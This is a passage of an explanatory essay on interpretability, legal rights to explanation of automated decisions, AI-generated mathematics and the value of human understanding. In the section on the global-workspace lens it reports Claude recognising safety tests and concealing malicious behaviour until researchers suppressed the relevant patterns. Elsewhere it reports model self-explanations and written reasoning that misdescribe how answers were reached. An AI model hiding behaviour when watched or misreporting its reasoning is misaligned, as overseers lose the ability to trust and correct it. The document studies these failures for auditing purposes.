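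Suppose a model has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It could use these pairs of outputs:

dog = (1, 0)

tax = (−0.5, 0.87)

rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first neuron reads −0.5, the concept could be tax or rain, and we need the second neuron's reading to distinguish them. To check for tax, we multiply each reading by the matching number for tax and add the results. The sum is about 1 if only tax is present and −0.5 if only dog or only rain is. If tax and rain are present together, the check for each gives only 0.5, so the scheme works best when few concepts are active at once. In a real model, researchers have to find such combinations among many thousands of neurons without knowing beforehand which concepts to look for.

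### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have explained some very small networks almost completely. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 60 + 70 = 17, because the count returns to 0 after 112 and 130 − 113 = 17. The network was trained on the answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and had to compute the rest.

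The researchers noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, and that the waves had only a few frequencies. This suggested that the network was converting each number into an angle, like that of a clock hand. If the number a corresponds to the angle wa, turning the hand by wa and then by wb brings it to w(a + b). Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

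The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest. If the network used a single hand that went round once in 113 steps, the numbers on either side of the correct answer would score 0.998, almost as high. The network used five hands, which go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times in 113 steps, and added their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

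As evidence that the network worked this way, the researchers found that this formula accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. With everything else removed, it did slightly better than the intact network, so the unexplained part seems to have been mostly noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, and accuracy did not change.

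The explanation revealed gradual learning that ordinary test scores had missed. The network quickly memorised its training examples but failed on new ones until about 10,000 rounds of training, when it suddenly became accurate. By measuring how well it performed using only the five frequencies, the researchers found that the clock method had been forming since about round 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

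This meets the definition of understanding because the researchers can explain the network's answers and predict what removing a frequency will do, and anyone who disagrees can repeat the experiment. But the network did only one task, people already knew the mathematics, and Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work.

Explaining one network may not explain another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different methods of clock addition. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

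### Tracing an answer in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to trace how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers. Because a single neuron can represent several concepts, they trained a "replacement model" to imitate the neurons, a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement has 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the features had influenced one another, kept the most important ones, and grouped and labelled those by hand.

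When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. A shortcut also led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered Sacramento.

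The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work, so the figure is not the share of the model's behaviour that they have explained. The replacement model also differs from the original in ways that they can measure but not interpret. It copies from the original which earlier words to draw information from, and the graphs do not show why those words are selected.

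With practice, a researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, not counting further checks. Each graph covers a single prompt, so someone who did nothing else could study perhaps one or two thousand prompts a year.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a particular part of a model's activity, the concepts that it is ready to put into words. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the internal numbers affects what the model writes later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. Leaving out some rescaling, their "lens" calculates

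word scores = W × J × h

Here, h is the list of internal numbers at one point in the text, J is their average effect on the final layer, and W converts the final layer into a score for each word. A high score means the numbers in h generally make the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the calculation. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

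These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, but some tasks depend heavily on them. When the researchers suppressed the strongest patterns across many layers, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right, yet it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage. The model then called the language French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Anthropic says these patterns are not involved in most of what a language model does.

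Neither study of Claude measures what share of the model's behaviour it explains. That share would be hard to define, because nobody can list everything that people might ask Claude. The addition network, by contrast, has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check their explanation against all of them.

The lens can still detect things that behavioural tests would miss. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its output, a sign that the model had recognised the test. Suppressing the patterns corresponding to those words sometimes revealed malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

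However, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the lens is enough to monitor a model. A harmful behavior that training has made automatic might bypass these patterns, as writing in Spanish did. The lens also lists single words, so it may not clearly show a plan whose main idea has no one-word name.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock addition, now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and his colleagues reproduced the core findings on an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he predicts that the lens will be moderately useful for auditing, mainly by suggesting hypotheses that auditors had not considered. He expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation.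 This is a much more modest aim than the nearly complete explanation he helped find for the addition network, but it may be more realistic for large models.

An audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a model is safe, as Lindsey and colleagues warn about their own method. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and their method would detect such a goal one time in five. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to

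(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

### Explanations that mislead

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two main paths in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The texts the model learned from usually explain addition this way, but the explanation does not describe the two paths the researchers found. Developers also report that the reasoning a model writes out before answering is often an unreliable record of how it reached the answer.

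Interpretability tools can also mislead people. A replacement model may reach the right answer by a route that the original model doesn't take, so the researchers tested the path through Texas on the original. Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences, which can express relationships that a list of words cannot, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that these descriptions are more likely to be made up.

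Researchers can test an explanation tool by applying it to a network whose numbers have been scrambled. Scrambling removes what training put there, so if the tool still produces an equally convincing picture, its picture of the trained network is poor evidence of what that network learned. Researchers can also check whether an effect is specific to the patterns they have identified. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the patterns in their lens made Claude describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language, while other changes of the same size had little effect.

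Even a correct explanation may not help the person who receives it. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active even though the prompt never named the condition, and the model suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

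A doctor who saw this graph could question the diagnosis behind the suggestion. But the researchers did not test whether doctors make better decisions with these graphs, and they warn against trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. A useful trial would give some doctors the answer alone and others the answer with an explanation, and include cases where the model is wrong. The explanation would do harm if it made doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer. This is a real possibility, since the people who learned games from overly complex rules did worse than those who had no rules.

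### Models that are simple from the start

Developers can avoid many of these problems by building a model that people can read. The bank in the loan example could use a simple points list, and the woman it refused could dispute any entry.

The argument for doing this is strongest when a decision matters a lot to someone and depends on only a few facts. An explanation added to a complex model afterwards is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Suppose it agrees with the bank's real model for 95% of applicants. For the other 5%, it explains a decision the bank did not make, and those applicants cannot tell. If the simpler model agreed every time, the bank could use it to make the decisions instead.

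The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. Suppose the complex model judges 90% of 10,000 applicants correctly and the points list 88%. The points list then makes 200 more mistakes, and some of the applicants it misjudges are refused loans they would have repaid, which a clear explanation does little to make up for. But the bank should measure this gap rather than assume it, and should count the mistakes that applicants can correct once they see the list, such as a wrong income figure.

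This option is much less practical for a model that writes text or interprets photographs. Nobody has a points list that can translate a letter, so people must either use a model they cannot read or leave the task unautomated.

### Concepts that people may not have

Most interpretability research looks for concepts that people already use, such as Texas or deception. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) asks whether models may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate the pattern for such a distinction in a model, switch it on and off, and measure how it affects the model's answers, but still be unable to say what it represents. The lens already produces some word lists that its developers cannot interpret, though these may be noise.

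Pierucci and colleagues support their case with the mathematical fact that there are more possible properties of a model's internal states than there are finite descriptions. In a small example, ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, ways to choose a group of those states. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ descriptions that are 100 characters long, so nearly all the groups have no description of that length.

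But the same calculation applies to ten light switches, so it cannot show that models use any of these indescribable groups. Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments would have to settle this. People can learn distinctions that their language has no separate basic words for. Russian has such words for lighter and darker blue, and an English speaker can learn the difference in minutes. Grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's concepts, although nobody could fully put those concepts into words. So people may still be able to learn a concept that has no name, though some concepts may be too complex for anyone to learn.

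### From a model to a society

Even if researchers could completely explain any single model, people would still not understand many of the systems that models take part in. For example, a full explanation of the selling program in the 2010 flash crash would not explain the crash, which also depended on how other traders' programs reacted.

The same goes for laws and theorems. If an AI system drafts a statute, tracing its internal steps might show why it added an exception to clause 14. But a shopkeeper needs to know what the exception requires of her, which also depends on other laws and on how judges read it. Researchers might discover what led Claude to suggest a long chain of theta lifts for the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians would still have to work out why the chain proves the hypothesis. They could also understand the proof without knowing anything about the inside of Claude.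 Nanda and colleagues could explain why the network's method for clock addition gives correct sums because they already knew the trigonometry.

Groups of AI agents may be even harder to interpret. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that patterns with no human equivalent could spread among interacting agents while the messages people can read reveal only part of what is happening. This is speculation, but METR's investigators already struggled to understand the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged in July, even though those were made of recognisable words.

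Explaining systems of this size by hand would take far too long, so AI systems will probably do much of the explaining. People would then have to decide whether to trust the AI system that writes the explanation, as METR had to when GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. They need to trust it less if the explanation makes a prediction they can test themselves. If an AI system reports that a model answers a question by way of "spider", a researcher can swap in "ant" and see whether the answer changes to 6. This test works no matter who proposed the explanation, but it cannot show whether the AI system left out something more important. It is also much harder outside a single model, because nobody can rerun a real market with one program changed.

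## Legal rights to an explanation, and rules for publishing AI results

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of state-funded home care for disabled and elderly people who needed help with washing, dressing or eating. Nurses had previously assessed each person and set the hours using their own judgement. Now they entered the answers to a long questionnaire, and the software calculated the hours. Many people lost hours although their health had not improved. When they asked why, the nurses could not tell them, because they did not know how the software turned answers into hours.

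Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of some of these people, and details of the system came out in court. The software sorted people into groups according to their answers, and the group determined the hours. The lawyers also learned that the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, so some people received fewer hours than they should have. A federal court found that the state's letters had not adequately explained the cuts. A state court later ordered officials to stop using the system because they had adopted it without giving the public proper notice.

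These rules were opaque mainly because of secrecy and lack of training, and much less because they were complex. Once the state had disclosed them, lawyers and experts could work out what was wrong. But a letter explaining one person's cut would probably not have exposed the errors. A woman with cerebral palsy could have learned from it which group she was in, but somebody had to compare the software with the rules it was meant to follow to discover that the group was wrong.

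### A refused phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a machine makes on its own. The European Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that the customer might not pay. The customer asked how the agency had reached this assessment, and the agency invoked trade secrecy.

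The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, concisely and in terms the customer could follow. The customer had to be able to tell which personal data the agency had used, and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The agency also could not refuse just by calling the formula a trade secret. It had to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the customer's rights against the agency's.

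In a related 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the agency could say that the lender makes the decision, while the lender might not know how the agency calculated the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores credit. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even if an official made the final decision.

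These rules work well against secrecy and fairly well against lack of training. It is less clear what they require when nobody can explain the model. The court suggested that an agency might satisfy the regulation by telling people how different data would have changed the result. In the earlier loan example, the bank could tell the woman with 540 points that she would have scored 610 without a missed payment. She could then offer proof if she had never missed one.

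With a complex model, the bank may have many such explanations to choose from. If the model uses thirty yes-or-no facts, there are 4,060 ways to change three of them, and hundreds of these might lift her score above 600. One might involve a debt she never had. Another might be that she would have got the loan if she were older, lived elsewhere and had been longer in her job. Both explanations would be true, but only the first would help her challenge the refusal. The surest way to prevent this would be for lenders to use only models they can explain, but the court did not require that.

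### Can people use the explanations?

The Arkansas case shows that people can successfully contest a decision once they learn how a system works, but the people there had lawyers and a court that could compel the state to answer. Someone who gets an explanation by post has neither. Explanations that are too complex can also do harm, as the experiments with simple games showed.

A trial could directly measure how well different explanations help people find and correct errors. Researchers would plant errors in the files of volunteers applying for imaginary loans. Some volunteers would receive only the refusal, some an explanation of what would have changed the result, and some the full list of points used in scoring. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the error and got it corrected.

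Companies object that people will game a formula if they know how it works. Even individual explanations can reveal a simple formula. A few applicants who differ in the right ways could work out the whole points list by comparing their scores. But gaming is mostly a problem when the formula relies on facts that people can fake. An applicant who pays off a debt to raise her score may also have become a safer borrower.

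Another objection is cost, because a bank that refuses 100,000 people a year cannot have an analyst write to each of them. But the bank has to answer only those who ask, and if it uses a points list, it can print the answers automatically. The cost is much higher for a model that nobody can explain, and it seems reasonable for the company that chose the model to pay it.

### Rules written by mathematicians

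Nobody has a legal right to have a theorem explained, so mathematicians have relied on professional norms. In 2026 they began to set out what those norms require of people and companies using AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out on 2 June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It began at a conference of about 60 people the previous September. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months on the text and published it only once they all agreed, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. By the end of August more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

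The declaration says that mathematical arguments may be extremely long or difficult, but that understanding them should not, in principle, require proprietary knowledge or equipment. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and makes human authors solely responsible for correctness and citations. It suggests that professional bodies might require a human description of the central arguments in an AI-generated proof. It asks researchers to consider whether preserving these values is worth delaying results.

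Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the working group, told Gizmodo that disclosure of tools might be the easiest recommendation to carry out. Disclosure also does the least to help readers understand a proof, which can be incomprehensible even when they know that a model wrote every line.

The declaration admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions. When OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August, it expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effects, including the declaration's signatories (Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*). Other mathematicians soon complained that the results did not credit earlier work.

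The dispute became much angrier in September. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their research and copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

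Three days later, on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement saying that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". They argued that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. They also complained that companies announced solutions too hastily to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work (Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that the medallists had not had time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had. By October more than 8,000 other mathematicians had signed the statement.

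Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections would not age well. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. But people wrote those pages, and other specialists could question them about the parts they knew. Nobody can answer such questions about a new machine-made proof until somebody studies it, though Nguyen may be right that a group of mathematicians can often do so.

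### Advice that OpenAI could ignore

After the medallists' statement, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. Members may criticise OpenAI in public, but the group does not advise the company on how quickly to advance its internal mathematical research, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*.

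In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, the mathematician Martin Hairer (2026) acknowledged that AI companies could ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. But he argued that mathematicians could hardly complain about how the companies published results if they refused to suggest improvements when asked. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had cared about those standards.

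AGMAI received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its recommendations on 29 September. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest is advice for companies that continue anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should search for earlier work to cite, rewrite the proof in ordinary mathematical style, and support the people who will try to understand it. Existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets this funding, so that the companies do not direct the work.

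OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. The table compares the recommendations with what OpenAI did, as reported by Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), International Business Times and The Indian Express.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Tried about 4,000 problems on an unreleased model and plans more tests |
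| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used a GitHub repository, with procedures for revising and citing papers |
| Name the model and publish its prompts | Did neither |
| Publish summaries of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Published estimates of the computing used |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Included Lean proofs for 127 of 372 problems and promised more |
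| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, but no data on which ones it failed to solve |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised to fund conferences |

Part of a prompt did become public. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an instruction telling the model to solve the problem even if it was "open". The figure of 127 is lower than other counts of the formalized results, perhaps because OpenAI kept adding results.

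The advice may have influenced how OpenAI published, though the company might have released some of these details anyway. OpenAI still used a closed model, and ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, citing The New York Times, reported that the company seemed to pay less attention to the request about closed models. The group called the release the beginning of human understanding of the work, and said its involvement did not validate the results (Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*).

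The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, was harsher. It said OpenAI had ignored the central premise of the group's advice, and called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reported that the association urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. A boycott might put more pressure on OpenAI than advice does, but specialists who took part would have less say in how the company presents its results.

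### Disclosure, better writing and pace

Most of the group's recommendations deal with secrecy and would let outsiders judge how a company selected its results. Disclosure has already helped people find mistakes, such as a sign error that someone found within a day of the October release. The group also asked for data linking each written proof to its Lean version, which might have made it easier to spot the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes papers.

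Rewriting a proof in ordinary style helps readers who have the right training but cannot follow the machine's prose. Tao has complained that AI models sometimes spend pages on something obvious and then compress the hardest part into a few sentences, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. A good human or machine editor could correct this. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis, released in November with no conventional proof, fell far short of this recommendation. Even a well-written proof may contain ideas that take specialists months to absorb.

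The request to stop using closed models wouldn't necessarily slow the pace of results, because a company could satisfy it by releasing its model to everyone. Outside mathematicians would then be on a more equal footing with the company's own, and together they would probably produce unread proofs even faster. To limit the backlog, companies would have to hold off on new problems until people had worked through earlier results, or choose far fewer problems. Either approach would delay some useful theorems, and a company that waited could lose credit to one that didn't.

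Delaying publication of a result can also make it more opaque. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the basic forces of nature, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). But OpenAI had announced the result while other mathematicians could not check it, so the delay only seemed to answer the medallists' complaint about rushed announcements. The advisory group had asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI could have published the manuscript with a clear warning that it was unchecked, and saved the publicity for later.

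Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Mathematicians have more control over their own time than over AI companies. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts, and making more room for exposition in publishing. It acknowledges that many of its proposals may temporarily add to the burden on academic staff.

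Such changes could help considerably. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, the 20 specialists' departments counted auditing as research and gave each specialist 20 hours a month for it instead of four. The specialists could then audit ten claims a month, as many as the laboratory first produced, but they would fall behind again once claims became easier to produce.

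## Is this a loss, or ordinary reliance on experts?

Paying specialists to study proofs that a computer has already checked makes sense only if their understanding is worth the money. A sceptic can argue that it isn't, because people have always relied on things they don't understand and have mostly benefited.

Read (1958) claimed in *I, Pencil* that nobody on Earth knows how to make a pencil. The cedar came from the American West Coast, the graphite from Ceylon and the clay from Mississippi, and the eraser contained rapeseed oil and Italian pumice. Loggers, miners and chemists each knew their own job, and even the pencil company's president had only a tiny share of the know-how. Yet the United States produced about 1.5 billion pencils a year.

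Scientists depend on one another in much the same way. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a short physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find 47 that involved a rare kind of particle. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number was calculated. None of them could have revised the theory if the results required it, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

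Hardwig concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. If papers like this one contain knowledge, then either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or only the community knows them.

Even doctors sometimes use treatments without fully understanding how they work. They did so with general anaesthesia for more than a century, and they still do with lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder.

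### Is reliability enough?

Suppose Cora believes something because Ben told her, and Ben believes it because Ann told him. Hardwig added that their beliefs are sound only if Ann, or someone she relies on, has evidence for the claim itself. If a neural network that nobody can explain takes Ann's place, it is less clear who has that evidence.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks this is a serious problem. On the usual account, scientists must trust colleagues whose work they cannot check, but they can trust only people they can hold accountable. Nobody can hold a neural network accountable, and no colleague can vouch for everything it learned in training.

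In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) replies that scientists do not need to trust the network. They need good evidence that it is reliable for the job, and trustworthy people who have tested it properly. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. On this view the chain still ends with people, but their evidence is about how well the program has performed, not why a protein has its shape. Zakharova also defends AlphaFold, arguing that its predictions can be scientific knowledge if they are properly integrated into the collective work of science.

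A good record may not be enough in a particular case, though. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that doctors who rely on an opaque system may lack knowledge even when they have evidence that it is reliable, because their beliefs could easily be false. For example, the weather models trained without strong cyclones were badly wrong about Hurricane Lee despite their good overall scores.

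Some people might accept that risk in return for faster discovery. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics they can communicate to each other but not to people. In that case, they write, attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress". They do not recommend giving up on understanding, because an explicit theory can fail in a way that points to a better one, whereas people can only retrain a black-box predictor when it fails. They add that the deepest advances in physics often began where data were scarce, which would leave a predictor little to learn from.

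### Who holds the understanding

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge and assume, for the sake of argument, that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. But they deny that relying on AI is like relying on a colleague. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurement may not understand it, but the colleague does and has to answer questions about it. Few researchers could calculate by hand what their statistical software calculates, but specialists can explain the method. AI, however, can take over a whole task, including the checking and criticism that would expose mistakes, and leave nobody who understands it.

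If the chemist at the factory in Read's "I, Pencil" left, the company could hire another who had learned from other chemists. Suppose an AI system had devised the mixture of graphite and clay, a second system had tested it, and nobody knew why the mixture wrote well. The factory could go on making pencils until the clay ran out, but then its staff would have to ask the AI system for a new mixture or start from nothing.

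Heidari and Mohseni say only that understanding "usually" passed to other people in the past. Organisations could lose it completely long before AI. The investigators of the 2003 blackout, for example, never learned when or why FirstEnergy had adopted its unusually high limit for the Sammis-Star line. Science has survived many such losses, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that understanding is a matter of degree and that no community ever has all of it. They ask whether a practice moves the community towards understanding or away from it, which is sensible but doesn't establish how much loss is too much.

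The loss may also build up over time. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help later understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and they had saved no significant time. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, also worries about employers' incentives. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university has a reason to train fewer students, and eventually there may be too few people who can correct the system.

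### Three reasons to value understanding

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to value understanding. The intrinsic reason is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The instrumental reason is that people who understand a system can foresee, diagnose and fix its failures. The third reason is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

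Heidari and Mohseni accept that the instrumental ground would count for less if people proved, without relying on the AI systems themselves, that those systems were reliable and aligned with human aims. They think the other two grounds would be as strong as before. They compare self-determination to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote.

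The comparison works well for decisions about goals but is less convincing as a reason for people to understand mechanisms. A town council deciding whether to build a flood barrier needs to know what it would cost, which streets it would protect and who would lose land. An AI system proved safe could supply those answers without the councillors understanding the fluid dynamics, which they probably don't understand now. Self-determination would still require people to understand their choices, but the case for understanding why the barrier works would rest mostly on the intrinsic value of understanding. That value is real, but few people would give up many lives for it.

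### Four colours

The four-colour theorem is a useful test because mathematicians have had a partly unreadable proof of it for half a century. It says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. (Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a corner do not share a border.) Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using computer programs that covered a billion cases, according to Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*.

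Mathematicians understood the plan of the proof. It is enough to consider maps where three borders meet at every corner. Let V be the number of corners, E the number of borders and F the number of countries, counting the outside as one. Each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Combining this with Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, gives

2E = 6F − 12

Each border is a side of two countries, so 2E is also the total number of sides. The average country therefore has slightly fewer than six sides, and at least one country has five or fewer.

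Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with as few countries as possible. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country with one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. Ruling out a country with four neighbours takes a little more work. The simple argument fails for a country with five neighbours, which is where Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof went wrong. Nobody noticed the error for about a decade.

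Appel and Haken considered groups of countries instead. They listed 1,476 groups and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of them but could not contain any. So no such map exists.

Appel and Haken's proof was too detailed for almost any reader. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas quotes their description of it: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages of further diagrams, 400 microfiche pages, and claims that had taken about 1,200 hours of computer time to verify. They admitted that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail. One master's student checked about 40% of the first part in a year. Checking all of it would not have given him a short explanation of why four colours are enough. In 1998 Thomas still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood".

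According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians accepted the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases. But doubts lasted for almost twenty years. Some were about the roughly 10,000 cases that people had worked through by hand, in which others had found several small errors. Thomas and three colleagues tried to verify the proof, gave up and wrote their own. Theirs needs only 633 groups and uses computers for both sets of cases, and others have verified it independently. Gonthier credits this proof, along with a definitive monograph on the original, with clearing up most of the doubts. He later checked the whole argument in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. To confirm what this version proves, a reader needs only about 200 of its roughly 60,000 lines.

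Better checking seems to have done the most to end the doubts, as Ortmann's view would suggest, and mathematicians did not wait for a short explanation. But Thomas and his colleagues could simplify the proof because they understood its plan, which a bare certificate would not have given them. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis falls between these two cases, because Alpöge could describe its central idea but did not fully understand all its methods.

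### Lives, and machines as colleagues

If AI-run science could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human understanding would cost lives. Heidari and Mohseni's best reply, which answers much of this objection, is that doctors could use a new drug as soon as trials showed that it worked, and researchers could look for the reason afterwards. They also argue that a society that uses what it does not understand is less able to foresee and correct the consequences, and that in an extreme case its survival might depend on being able to rebuild the systems it relies on.

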